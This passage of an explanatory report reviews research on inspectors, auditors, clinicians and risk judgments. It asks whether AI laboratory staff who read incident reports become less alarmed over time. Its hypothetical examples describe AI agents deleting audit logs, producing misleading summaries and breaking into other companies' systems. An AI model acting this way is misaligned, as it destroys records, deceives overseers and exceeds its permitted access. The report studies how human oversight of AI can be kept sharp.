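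Ball and colleagues estimate that rotating investigators would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel. The estimate comes from their model, not from a trial of rotation.

### When rules force the change

US rules require the lead partner on a public company's financial audit to hand over to another partner after a fixed number of years. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz examined audits from 2008 to 2014. The sample included 3,300 clients of the six largest audit firms and 2,385 mandatory partner changes, according to CPA Practice Advisor.

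They found no evidence that audit quality declined, on average, as a partner stayed with a client, and little support for the idea that a new partner's fresh look improves the audit. Audit hours rose after a forced change of partner and fell back as the new partner settled in. New inspectors in Florida also seem to have put in more effort on a first visit. The audit result is a reason not to assume that the extra effort improves the work, because a new partner may spend the hours learning what her predecessor already knew.

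This doesn't show that bringing in someone new is useless, because the rule replaces the lead partner while the audit firm and often much of the team stay the same. Firms also have people shadow the role in advance. Someone who has watched the old partner make decisions may have adopted his standards before taking over, as a new hire can under normalization of deviance.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' conduct, done for the suppliers' customers. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the factory before, as inspectors did in Florida. But less experienced and less trained teams also reported fewer, the reverse of what Jin and Lee found for novices. People new to auditing may miss violations because they don't recognize them. Auditors also reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the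 audit, as we would expect if personal stakes influence reporting.

### "Dirty" and "filthy"

Two surveys in Indiana came closer to the proposed test by giving more and less experienced health inspectors the same written material. For *Health Inspectors' Perceptions of the Words Used to Describe Violations*, Choi and Almanza (2012) collected 24 completed questionnaires at a meeting of a food protection committee. The respondents read statements such as "The sink in the kitchen was dirty" and rated on a seven-point scale how risky consumers would think it was to eat there.

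Inspectors with at least 15 years of experience rated some words lower than less experienced inspectors did and others higher. They rated "unsanitary" lower (3.92 against 5.07), but gave higher ratings to a "filthy" sink (6.42 against 5.30) and a "dirty" one (5.25 against 4.58). For the sink, the veterans' averages ranged from 3.50 for "unsanitary" to 6.42 for "filthy", while the less experienced group's averages all fell between 4.25 and 5.30. The veterans apparently drew sharper distinctions between the words, which looks more like knowledge of a professional vocabulary than reduced concern.

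However, the evidence is weak. With 24 people and dozens of statements, a few differences would turn up by chance. The "less experienced" group included anyone with under 15 years in the job, so many of them were hardly newcomers. The inspectors were also guessing how consumers would react, not reporting how worried they were themselves.

The larger survey, *Factors That Influence Whether Health Inspectors Write Down Violations on Inspection Reports* (Johnson, Almanza and Nelson, 2014), asked 116 inspectors how likely they would be to write down each of four violations, including chicken held for service at 130°F and insecticide stored next to food. Years of experience made no significant difference, and the averages for the experience groups differed by less than chance alone would usually produce.

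This is probably the best evidence from inspection against a general dulling effect, because everyone judged the same cases. But only eight of the 116 inspectors had been inspecting for less than a year, so the survey could easily have missed a difference that disappears early, like the one among Florida's novices. The insecticide case also left little room for disagreement, since three-quarters gave it the highest score.

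In the same survey, inspectors said they would be slightly less likely to write down a violation if they had known the manager for several years and inspected the site many times. The average answer was 3.71 on a scale where 4 meant no effect, though people may understate such an influence when reporting on themselves.

### From kitchens to incident files

Inspectors who were new to a Florida restaurant were usually experienced, and the average inspection came after its inspector had done 1,535 others. The 27% gap is therefore mostly a difference between experienced inspectors at unfamiliar and familiar sites. The closest equivalent at an AI laboratory would be an experienced reviewer who moves to a model she has never worked with, and the Florida result suggests that she might report more than the colleague she replaces. The result is little evidence of how she would compare with a new graduate.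 The inspection studies conflict on whether novices report more than experienced inspectors. Novices reported more in Florida, inexperienced teams reported less in the factory audits, and experience made no detectable difference in Indiana.

A restaurant can also change its behavior once it knows who is coming, and a device plant can relax its standards. An incident file stays the same whoever reads it, so any part of the gap that comes from the site's reaction to the inspector should disappear when veterans and newcomers rate the same file.

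Inspectors also have to find violations before they can judge them. A returning inspector who records fewer violations may have seen the mold behind the refrigerator and let it pass, or she may never have looked there. Only the first would reflect a judgment of severity. The proposed test gives everyone an incident that somebody has already written up, so it could show no gap between veterans and newcomers at a laboratory whose veterans had stopped opening the logs. To detect that, researchers would have to give both groups the raw logs and count the incidents each group finds.

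## Clinicians judging other people's pain

Pain researchers have run studies close to the proposed test for decades. They show experienced and inexperienced judges the same patient, face or video and ask how much it hurts. The judges are shown the pain they have to rate, whereas a restaurant inspector has to find the mold first. The patient can usually rate the pain with a number too, which gives a rough standard for checking the judges' ratings.

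Prkachin, Solomon and Ross (2007), in *Underestimation of Pain by Health-Care Providers*, review research on how clinicians judge patients' pain and divide the errors into two kinds, which correspond to discrimination and threshold. In a widely cited 1983 study by Teske and colleagues, nurses made both kinds of error. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the patients' (r = 0.38) and were lower on average, significantly so for chronic pain. Most later studies have also found that clinicians rate pain lower than patients do.

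The patient's own pain rating is an imperfect standard because nobody can check it. A patient who has never been badly hurt may call a broken wrist a 9, and a nurse who calls it a 6 may have the same amount of pain in mind. Prkachin and colleagues therefore use "underestimate" to mean only that the judge's rating is lower than the patient's.

### Years of experience

Choinière and colleagues (1990) compared nurses' and patients' ratings of pain from severe burns. According to Prkachin and colleagues, nurses with more clinical experience were more likely to underestimate the pain, and less experienced nurses were more likely to overestimate it. Without the patients' ratings, the researchers could not have known that the less experienced nurses were also wrong.

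In a later study of children's burns, nurses with less than five years' experience rated pain during dressing changes more accurately than their senior colleagues did, according to *A Painful Reality* (Pediatrics Nationwide, Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2016). The nurses used the FLACC scale (face, legs, activity, cry, consolability), which the article describes as a standard tool for children of all ages. The study's senior author worried that nurses on a specialized burn unit too often underrated both mild and severe pain.

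Other studies have found no effect of experience. Prkachin and colleagues cite four, along with two more in which underestimation grew with experience. One of the four also concerned burns, and its nurses and patients roughly agreed in about half of 49 cases. More recently, *Nurses' Assessments Versus Patients' Self-Assessments of Postoperative Pain* compared 103 nurses with 103 surgical patients. The nurses' median rating was 3 and the patients' was 4, a difference that could easily be chance, and no recorded characteristic of the nurses affected it. But about three-quarters of these nurses had worked for at least seven years, so the study had few newcomers. *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, a study in an emergency department, found no physician characteristic that independently predicted underestimation.

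Questionnaires about empathy sometimes give the opposite result. In *Evaluating the relationship between pain empathy, knowledge and attitudes among nurses*, a survey of 177 nurses in North China, the average pain-empathy score rose from 2.61 in the youngest age group to 3.28 in the oldest, which had only 19 members. *A scoping review of factors associated with pain empathy among nursing professionals* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers 27 studies, some of which also found higher scores among older nurses. Most of these studies used questionnaires about how nurses respond to other people's pain, including the discomfort they feel themselves, rather than having nurses estimate how much a particular patient hurts. A veteran could therefore report more empathy than a newcomer and still rate a patient's pain lower.

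Beginners may also be unusually alert. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* reports that medical students' ratings of painful faces fell with seniority, largely because the youngest students gave higher ratings than the other groups, including people with no medical education. The study suggests that students start out highly vigilant for signs of illness and pain, and that this wears off. A laboratory that compared veterans only with new hires could therefore mistake the end of a beginner's extra vigilance for a loss of ordinary concern. Adding a group from outside the field would help distinguish the two.

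### Physicians watching needles

Cheng and colleagues (2007) compared physicians who practice acupuncture with people who had never done it. The team's conference abstract, *Expertise Modulates the Perception of Pain in Others* (Chou, Cheng and colleagues), describes 14 physicians with at least two years' acupuncture experience and 14 controls of similar age and education. Participants lay in a brain scanner and watched 120 three-second animations of a mouth, hand or foot. An acupuncture needle pricked the skin in half of the animations, and a cotton swab touched it in the other half. Both groups rated the same animations after the scan.

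The physicians rated the needle pricks at about 3 out of 10, while the controls rated them at about 7, according to HealthDay's *Brain 'Switch' Helps Doctors Deal With Patients' Pain*. The controls also had stronger activity in the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, two regions that respond when people feel pain or see others in pain. The physicians had stronger activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help control emotion.

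Decety, Yang and Cheng (2010), in *Physicians down-regulate their pain empathy response*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp because a brain scanner is too slow to show when the two groups begin to differ. They showed still pictures of the same kind to 15 internal-medicine physicians and 15 controls without medical training. In the controls, responses to needles and swabs differed after about a tenth of a second, and again after a little more than a third of a second. The physicians showed no detectable difference at either point. On average, they rated the pain at 3.28 out of 10, half the controls' 6.56, and the gap was about 2.7 times the typical spread within a group.

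On a tenth of the trials, participants also had to say whether the picture showed pain, and everyone answered correctly. So the physicians could still tell a needle from a swab, but this task is too easy to show whether they had become worse at telling moderate pain from severe pain.

The two groups scored about the same on questionnaires about empathy and sensitivity to their own pain. This is some evidence against selection, the possibility that unusually unfeeling people go into medicine. But with 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

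Both studies compared the physicians with controls, not with the people in the pictures, so they don't show whether the physicians underestimated the pain. The physicians' rating of 3 may well be more accurate than the controls' 7, because acupuncture needles are thin and someone who inserts them for a living has heard many patients say how much they hurt.

### A stretched scale

Clinicians' lower ratings may also come from a stretched scale, as when a veteran saves a 5 for the worst incident she has ever seen. Suppose that a nurse likewise reserves 10 for the worst pain she has seen and rates every other patient in proportion:

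$$\text{rating} = 10 \times \frac{\text{this patient's pain}}{\text{worst pain she has seen}}$$

Suppose we could measure pain in common units, and two nurses who saw the same patient agreed completely about how much he hurt and when to treat him.

| | New nurse | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain she has seen | 50 units | 100 units |
| This patient's pain | 30 units | 30 units |
| Her rating | 6 | 3 |
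| Pain at which she gives a strong painkiller | 25 units | 25 units |
| Her rating at that point | 5 | 2.5 |

The veteran nurse and the new nurse would both give the patient the painkiller at once. The veteran's pain rating is half the new nurse's, the ratio that Decety and colleagues found, but she is no less concerned. Her lower rating can still do harm if other people act on it. If the hospital gives strong painkillers only for ratings of 4 or higher, her rating is too low for the patient to get them.

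Researchers can test for a stretched scale with anchoring vignettes, or by asking nurses for a decision instead of a rating, such as which of two patients they would treat first or how long they would let a particular patient wait. A nurse whose scale has stretched should answer these questions as she did when she was new.

Several findings suggest that stretching isn't the whole explanation. Decety and colleagues recorded people's electrical responses as they looked at the pictures, before they rated them, so a different use of the rating scale can't easily account for the physicians' weaker response. *The Empathetic Involvement of Nurses in the Context of Neuroscience* describes a study of 100 nurses in China in which those with longer service judged pain in hospital as less severe but perceived more pain in patients at home. A nurse with a stretched scale should give lower ratings in both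 places. Habituation specific to the hospital would fit these results better, as would a habit of controlling one's feelings at work.

Prkachin and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which more experienced nursing students showed less sympathy and concern when watching simulated interviews with patients. In a 1994 study of cancer patients, pain management was substantially poorer when physicians and patients disagreed about the pain. If clinicians were only using different numbers, treatment shouldn't suffer, unless they were following a rule like the hospital's. But the cancer study looked at disagreement in general and did not show that experience caused it.

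### Dulled alarm or controlled emotion?

Decety and colleagues argue that physicians learn to regulate their response to other people's pain. A surgeon who flinched at every needle would do the job poorly, and constant distress can lead to burnout. On this account, dampening their alarm leaves physicians more attention for helping the patient. Unlike a habituated judge, the physician actively suppresses the response, perhaps unconsciously.

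The extra prefrontal activity in the acupuncture physicians is evidence of regulation, because habituation alone would reduce activity in some regions without increasing it in others. This evidence is fairly weak, since the same regions are also involved in attention and in thinking about what other people feel. The electrical recordings are harder to interpret, because a response that is missing after a tenth of a second may have been suppressed very early or may never have begun. Decety and colleagues accept that familiarity with needles may have contributed by making the pictures draw less attention.

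A weaker brain response can also occur without a lower rating. In the medical-student study, one group of students rated faces about the same as people without medical education did. Yet in a second experiment, activity in the insula and cingulate cortex tracked the pain ratings less closely in those students than in the untrained group. Brain scans of AI staff reading incident files would therefore be a poor substitute for asking them how serious the incidents are.

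Neither needle study involved treatment, so neither shows that the physicians used the attention they had supposedly freed. The few studies of patients' outcomes conflict. Prkachin and colleagues contrast the cancer study with a study of back pain, in which patients whose physiotherapists had underestimated their pain reported less pain and moved better four weeks later. *Differences in acute pain perception* likewise found that every patient whose pain the physicians had underestimated improved, and took this as a sign that the physicians' ratings were more objective.

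This inference is shaky. Patients count as underestimated when their own rating is high compared with the clinician's, so the group will include many people who gave an unusually high number that day. Their next rating would probably be lower whatever the clinician thought or did. This effect, called regression to the mean, could produce the apparent benefit even if the physicians' calm or objectivity made no difference.

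Emotional regulation may help a physician work, but Decety and colleagues acknowledge that it may also lead her to underestimate how severe a patient's pain is. An incident reviewer would benefit less from it, because reading a file doesn't require a steady hand.

### Knowing which pains matter

Experienced clinicians might also give lower ratings because they know which pains are dangerous. A nurse asked how much a patient hurts may partly rate how worried she is. She would then give a low number to a patient whose pain is frightening but that she recognizes as harmless.

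The pattern of errors does not fit this well. In an emergency-department study by Puntillo and colleagues (2003), which Prkachin and colleagues summarize, nurses' pain ratings were 54% to 68% as high as patients'. The gap was smallest for headaches, fractures and pain from compressed nerves. It was among the largest for abdominal problems, although abdominal pain can signal an emergency such as appendicitis and most headaches are harmless. *Medical Evidence Influence on Inpatients and Nurses Pain Ratings Agreement* examined how nurses' ratings depended on what they knew of a patient's pain and treatment over the previous day, and concluded that this information may bias their judgment.

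Experience may also make clinicians more suspicious. Kappesser, Williams and Prkachin (2006) showed hospital physicians and nurses videos of patients with shoulder pain. Judging from the face alone, they rated the pain about 4 points below the patients' own ratings on a 15-point scale. Telling them the patients' ratings cut the gap to 2.5 points. When they were also told that some patients were faking pain to obtain opioids, the gap widened again to about 3.5. A clinician who has met many such patients may be suspicious without being warned. Her suspicion might be justified on average, but it would lead her to underrate honest patients' pain too.

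The clearest evidence against a simple effect of exposure comes from a comparison of therapists and relatives. Prkachin and colleagues (2001) showed videos of shoulder patients to physical and occupational therapists, to people who had lived with someone in chronic pain, and to people with little experience of either kind. All three groups rated the pain lower than the patients did. Compared with the inexperienced group's ratings, the therapists' were further below the patients' and the relatives' were closer to them. If seeing a lot of pain were enough to dull people's response or stretch the scale they judge by, the relatives should also have given lower ratings than the inexperienced group.

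However, therapists and relatives differ in more than their exposure. Therapists have training, see many patients and sometimes have to cause pain, while relatives may have learned to read one person's face very well and have good reason to believe what it shows. To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers have to give some people more of it than others, as Prkachin and two colleagues did in 2004 with videos of faces in pain.

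## Experiments that change what people have experienced

In that 2004 experiment, people who first watched strong expressions of pain became less willing to say that later faces showed pain. The researchers decided what each person watched, so the result can't come from unfeeling people going into nursing or sensitive people leaving it.

Assigning exposure at random removes selection. If a coin toss decides which recruits read fifty incident files and which read none, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later gap between them comes from the reading. The design also removes most personal stakes, since recruits own no shares in the laboratory. It can't separate habituation from knowledge, because recruits also learn from the files. Their exposure is also much shorter than a veteran's, lasting hours or weeks rather than years.

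### Risks that people read about and risks that they sample

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, offered 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between gambles. Half read each gamble's payoffs and odds. The other half pressed two unmarked buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome each time, before choosing a gamble to play for money.

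In the problem most like a safety decision, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction expected if people who learn by experience give rare outcomes too little weight. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reports a similar reversal from two experiments with decks of cards. When the choice was between a certain $9 and a 90% chance of $10, 72% of people who saw the odds took the certain $9, but only 24% of people who drew cards did.

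Hertwig and colleagues give two reasons for this description–experience gap. Students took small samples, with a median of 15 presses across both buttons, and 78% of them met the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. The students also gave more weight to what they had seen last. Payoffs in the second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

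Both papers use vaccination to explain why doctors and parents disagree. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a common childhood vaccine. The doctor knows the same figure but also remembers many uneventful injections. If she has vaccinated 2,000 children, there is an 87% chance that she has never seen a seizure.

### Fifty files without a disaster

Suppose that someone at an AI laboratory reads one misbehavior report a week, or about fifty a year, and that 1% of these incidents lead to serious harm. If the cases are independent, the chance that she sees no serious harm all year is

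$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

About 60% of people in her position would never see the harm during the year. Another 31% would see one case, which is 2% of their files, and 9% would see more. The average rate across all of them would match the true risk, but most people's own files would suggest that the risk is zero, even if they remembered every file perfectly and weighed it fairly.

A clean record does tell her something. To find out how much, we can look for the highest rate of harm that would still produce fifty clean files at least 5% of the time:

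$$(1-p)^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.058$$

Her year of clean files is therefore still compatible with a harm rate of nearly 6%. A common shortcut for estimating this upper bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean files. She would need about 300 clean files, or six years of weekly reading, to lower the bound to 1%.

Researchers disagree about how much of the description–experience gap comes from this arithmetic. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reports that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error, but argues that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. The sure-loss problem gives Fox and Hadar some support. Of the 25 students who sampled it, 12 saw the big loss less often than its probability implied, and all 12 gambled. The other 13 saw it at least that often, and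 six of them (46%) gambled. That is not far above the 36% who gambled among students who read the odds, though 13 people is a very small sample.

The dispute matters for correcting the weekly reader's low ratings. If they come from sampling error, showing her the company-wide harm rate should correct them. If she underweights rare events, she may accept that rate and still treat the next file as harmless.

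Either way, her concern should rise and fall sharply with recent events. Weber concludes that rare events worry people less than they should on average, but more than they should just after one has happened. A veteran who saw real damage last month might therefore rate the deleted log as more serious than a newcomer does. The newcomer's rating isn't necessarily more accurate, either. People who read about a rare risk tend to choose as if it were more probable than it is, so a new hire fresh from a briefing on catastrophic failures may give a small probability too much weight.

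Climate change, Weber's main subject, is a case where experts worry more than the public. She suggests this is because climate scientists have better information, rely more on statistics and models, and see the effects of warming directly in places such as the Arctic. On this account, concern depends on whether someone's experience includes the harm itself. AI staff who mostly read about averted harm have a very different kind of experience.

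### When luck looks like success

Other experiments study averted harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as well as the successful one, though only luck separated him from the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't.

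Treating a near miss as a success can be a mistake even for someone who revises their beliefs carefully. Suppose a company copies its logs every other day, so an agent that deletes a log has a 50% chance of destroying it permanently. The agent has deleted a log in 2 of 200 tasks, so the estimated chance of permanent loss is about 0.5% per task. The next task could end without harm in two ways.

| Next task | Estimated chance of deletion | Estimated chance of permanent loss |
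|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes nothing | 2/201 | 0.50% |
| The agent deletes a log that happens to have a copy | 3/201 | 0.75% |

The near miss should raise the estimate by half, while the uneventful task should hardly change it. This assumes the company knows that copies exist only half the time. If it did not know how reliable its copies were, finding one would be evidence that the safeguard works and would justify some reassurance.

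Dillon and Tinsley considered whether Bayesian updating explained their results. They concluded that people felt less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. A veteran might therefore give the same probability of damage as a newcomer and still say that the incident seems less dangerous. If a severity question doesn't specify whether to rate the probability of damage or how dangerous the incident seems, the answers would mix the two.

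The way people describe a near miss also changes how they respond to it. Dillon's *Close encounters* distinguishes resilient near misses, which people see as disasters that the system avoided, from vulnerable ones, which they see as disasters that almost happened. Seeing a near miss as resilient makes people less likely to protect themselves from the next hazard, while seeing it as vulnerable makes them more likely to. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) used settings that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm.

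Dillon and Tinsley studied hurricanes again in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015). Some participants read about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, some about one with a salient negative detail, and others about no near miss. Those who read about the near miss with no bad consequences were the least likely to take protective measures. They felt more optimistic in general than the others but were no fonder of risk, and their optimism statistically accounted for their choices.

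The invented incident file ends with someone restoring the audit log from a copy. These experiments suggest that people would rate the incident as more serious if the file said instead that "the log survived only because a copy happened to exist," even though the facts could be the same.

Professional experience doesn't seem to reliably protect people from becoming less cautious after a near miss. A research summary on Newswise describes studies in which risk experts and members of the public behaved less protectively after one. PsyPost reports an experiment in which 142 pilots read about others who took off into doubtful weather without an instrument rating, the qualification for flying without a clear view outside. The pilots treated close calls much like safe flights. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists, claims that safety professionals are almost the only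 people who routinely see near misses as warnings. Some may, but the experiments with risk experts and NASA staff are a reason not to assume it.

Evidence from real hazards is more mixed. Dillon describes a 1998 study of people in South Carolina who had evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. The false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about the next hurricane. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), airlines learned from near misses between 1990 and 2007, but only from types already known to have caused accidents. AI incidents often don't meet that condition, because a new kind of agent behavior has no accident history.

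Almost every file the weekly reader sees describes a harm that didn't happen. Each one may make her feel a little safer, although the experiments tested a few near misses at most and don't show how the effect builds up over years. Reading about a single near miss is enough to produce the effect, so it isn't habituation. It can also affect a newcomer who reads how the file ends, so the proposed test might find no gap between the groups even if both are too relaxed.

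### Repeated security warnings

The most direct evidence on habituation itself comes from research on the warnings that computers display before a user does something risky. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains as they looked at such warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetition. The decline was smaller for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance.

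A weaker visual response does not necessarily mean weaker concern, because the brain processes almost any familiar picture with less activity. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore also tested behavior. The researchers first combined brain scans with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week but recovered at least partly between days. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. Their adherence to the warnings fell substantially, but much less among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

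If people had learned only that the warnings were usually pointless, a new color or layout should have made little difference, because the message was the same. That changing the appearance helped therefore suggests habituation. But adherence also fell somewhat among users who saw the changing warnings. They may have habituated to the message as well as to its appearance, or they may have learned from installing apps without any visible harm.

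Like a long leave or an unfamiliar format, a startling event can help separate habituation from learning. Suppose the weekly reader now gives log deletions a 2.

| Change | If she has habituated | If she has learned that log deletions are mostly harmless |
|---|---|---|
| She spends a month away from incident files | Her next rating is higher, then falls again | Her rating stays at 2 |
| She reads the same facts in an unfamiliar format | Her rating is higher | Her rating stays at 2 |
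| She reads a startling, unrelated incident just before a log deletion | Her rating of the log deletion rises for a while | Her rating stays at 2 |

Researchers call these signs of habituation spontaneous recovery, stimulus specificity and dishabituation. None is conclusive alone. Habituation can outlast a month's rest, and the staff member may forget some of what she knows while she is away. An unfamiliar format may also make her read more slowly and notice a detail she would otherwise have missed. If all three changes raised her rating and she could name no new fact that justified it, the case for habituation would be fairly strong.

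A virtual-reality experiment on roadwork shows that the marks can easily mislead. In *Reducing Risk Habituation to Struck-By Hazards in a Road Construction Environment Using Virtual Reality Behavioral Intervention* (Kim, Anderson and Ahn, 2021), participants worked on a simulated road site while construction vehicles repeatedly passed close to them. They checked for the vehicles less often over time. Some then experienced a simulated collision and checked more afterwards, and the benefit was still there a week later.

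The revived checking looks like dishabituation, but a collision also teaches people that the vehicles can hit them. The change lasted a week, which favors learning, because a startling event usually revives a habituated response only briefly. The earlier decline could also reflect either habituation or learning, since each harmless pass was some evidence that the driver would steer clear. A demonstration in which a familiar kind of deletion causes real damage might restore the weekly reader's concern, but it would not show why her concern had faded.

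The studies of warnings and roadwork mostly measure whether people look. The weekly reader may habituate in the same way, skimming the hundredth report of a log deletion and never reaching the line about the misleading summary. Researchers could detect this by timing her on each file and asking her afterwards what it said. If she read the file as closely as a newcomer and still rated the incident a 2, inattention would not explain her rating.

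### When threats become rarer

Repeated judgment does not always make people more lenient. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, the share of blue dots fell from half to 6%. As blue dots became rare, they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

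The same shift occurred with more serious material. Participants started to judge neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rarer, and to reject innocuous research proposals when unethical ones became rarer. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to stay consistent prevented it. When blue dots became more common instead, the shift reversed, and participants became stricter about what counted as blue.

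The decision rule from signal detection theory recommends the opposite, asking for stronger evidence as serious cases become rarer. *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (Levari, 2022) later argued that people judge each item by its place among the others they have seen. If so, the shift would be similar to the stretching of the nurse's pain scale.

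The weekly reader's predicted ratings depend on what else she reads. If her company's safeguards improve and serious incidents become rare, she should start giving a 4 to files she would once have given a 2. If agents begin to break into other companies' systems every month, she should save her high scores for break-ins and rate the deleted log lower. A newcomer who had never read about a break-in would then rate the log higher than she does. Habituation would produce the same gap, but here it would appear even if her reaction to log deletions had not dulled.

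Researchers could separate the two explanations by controlling what recruits see. They could show two groups reports of the same 100 log deletions, mixed with trivial faults for one group and with break-ins for the other, and then ask both to rate the seriousness of one more deletion. If people habituate to log deletions, the two groups should give similar ratings, because both have seen the same number. If people judge by comparison, the group that read about break-ins should rate the deletion as less serious.

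## Fresh-eyes reviews in hospitals, nuclear plants and spaceflight

Hospitals, nuclear operators and NASA have all asked uninvolved people to check work in case those closest to it had grown used to its problems. These reviews resemble the proposed test, but most show whether someone new notices more problems, while the test measures whether someone new rates the same facts as more serious.

### Noticing and rating

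A count of reported problems mixes the two, as with the restaurant inspectors. Suppose three reviewers read an agent's logs, which contain 40 questionable actions.

| Reviewer | Actions noticed | Share of those rated serious | Actions reported as serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 32 | 50% | 16 |
| Inattentive veteran | 16 | 50% | 8 |
| Lenient veteran | 32 | 25% | 8 |

Both veterans report half as many serious actions as the newcomer. The inattentive veteran applies the same standard as the newcomer but skipped much of the log, so a second reader would catch what she missed. The lenient veteran saw everything the newcomer saw and judged it less serious.

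### A second reader for the fetal heart trace

During labor, a midwife may listen to the baby's heartbeat at intervals or monitor it continuously with a cardiotocograph (CTG), which also records the mother's contractions. In British maternity care, a second clinician then repeats the check, a rule called "fresh eyes," or "fresh ears" for listening. *'Fresh Eyes' in maternity care* (Hyslop-Peart, 2026) gives the recommended frequency as hourly for continuous monitoring and every four hours for listening. Under the national guideline, the second clinician is expected to review the case in person, according to NHS Scotland's *Newly Qualified Midwife (NQM)/Early Career Midwife (ECM) Support for CTG Reviews*.

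Hyslop-Peart, who leads on fetal monitoring at a Manchester hospital trust, points out that national guidance doesn't settle who may do the second review, how soon after the first it should happen, or what to do when the two clinicians disagree. Hospitals have therefore written their own rules. She warns that without evaluation, people may assume that fresh eyes works. She is surveying staff and mothers across the UK about how hospitals use the rule and how people experience it, but the survey doesn't measure whether it prevents harm.

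Two equally fresh readers can still disagree about a trace. *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation*, a 2025 review, notes that a practitioner may read the same trace differently at different times. *Interobserver agreement among midwives in cardiotocography interpretation using the 2015 FIGO guidelines* describes agreement as moderate at best, both between readers and between one reader's repeated readings.

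When judgments vary this much, any second reading will catch some errors. Suppose each reader flags 70% of dangerous traces and 20% of harmless ones, readers err independently, and staff act if either of two readers flags a trace.

| | Dangerous traces missed | Harmless traces flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 30% | 20% | 1.37 | +0.16 |
| Two readers | 9% | 36% | 1.70 | −0.49 |

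The pair in the example misses far fewer dangerous traces, even though neither reader is fresher or more skilled than the other. To show that freshness matters, researchers would have to compare a second reader who is new to the labor with one who has been in the room throughout.

The pair also raises nearly twice as many false alarms, which can have serious consequences in maternity care. The midwife study notes that CTG monitoring has not achieved the reductions in infant deaths and cerebral palsy that were its purpose, and has an association with more cesarean sections. Repeating the review adds to the problem. If each hourly review wrongly flagged 5% of healthy traces, about a third of healthy eight-hour labors would have at least one false alarm:

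$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

This again assumes independent errors. In practice, one odd-looking but harmless trace might cause several of the alarms, and fewer labors would be affected.

A fresh reader may also soon become familiar with the case. A local guideline from NHS Frimley calls its version a "buddy system." If the buddy is the same colleague for the whole shift, she has already read the trace seven times before the eighth review. She also usually knows how to read a CTG and is new only to this labor. The rule therefore guards against the effects of hours of exposure to one case, whereas the proposed test concerns years of exposure to a type of case.

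Even so, fetal monitoring comes fairly close to testing how clinicians rate the same evidence, because both look at the same trace. They classify it as normal, suspicious or pathologic under the international guideline used in the midwife study. If hospitals asked both clinicians to mark the features they saw before classifying the trace, researchers could tell whether the two disagreed because they noticed different features or because they judged the same features differently.

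### When one anesthetist relieves another

In maternity care, the second reader works alongside the first. When one anesthetist relieves another during an operation, the new one assesses the patient with fresh eyes, but the one who knows what has happened so far leaves.

Early research on errors in anesthesia relied on interviews. *Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (Cooper, Newbower and colleagues, 2002, a reprint of a 1978 paper) describes 359 preventable incidents collected from 47 interviews at one teaching hospital. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984) extended the interviews to 139 anesthesiologists, residents and nurse-anesthetists and covered more than 1,000 incidents.

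Interviewers can ask about errors that a relieving anesthetist discovered and errors that the change of staff caused, but the two counts are hard to compare. An anesthetist who takes over and finds a disconnected tube will remember it. If her predecessor forgot to mention an allergy and the patient later got worse, she may never learn why.

Larger studies have avoided this problem by comparing what happened to patients. *Intraoperative Transitions of Anesthesia Care* examined 138,932 surgical patients at the Cleveland Clinic. The share who died or had a major complication in the hospital rose from 8.8% to 21.2% as the number of handovers increased. Long operations tend to involve more handovers and sicker patients, which could explain much of that rise, but the association remained statistically significant in an adjusted analysis.

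A 2018 JAMA study examined complete handovers, in which the first anesthetist does not come back. According to HospiMedica's *Anesthesiologist Handoffs Affect Post-Surgical Outcomes*, 44% of patients with a complete handover died, were readmitted to the hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, compared with 29% of other patients. After adjustment, handovers were still associated with deaths and major complications, but not with readmissions.

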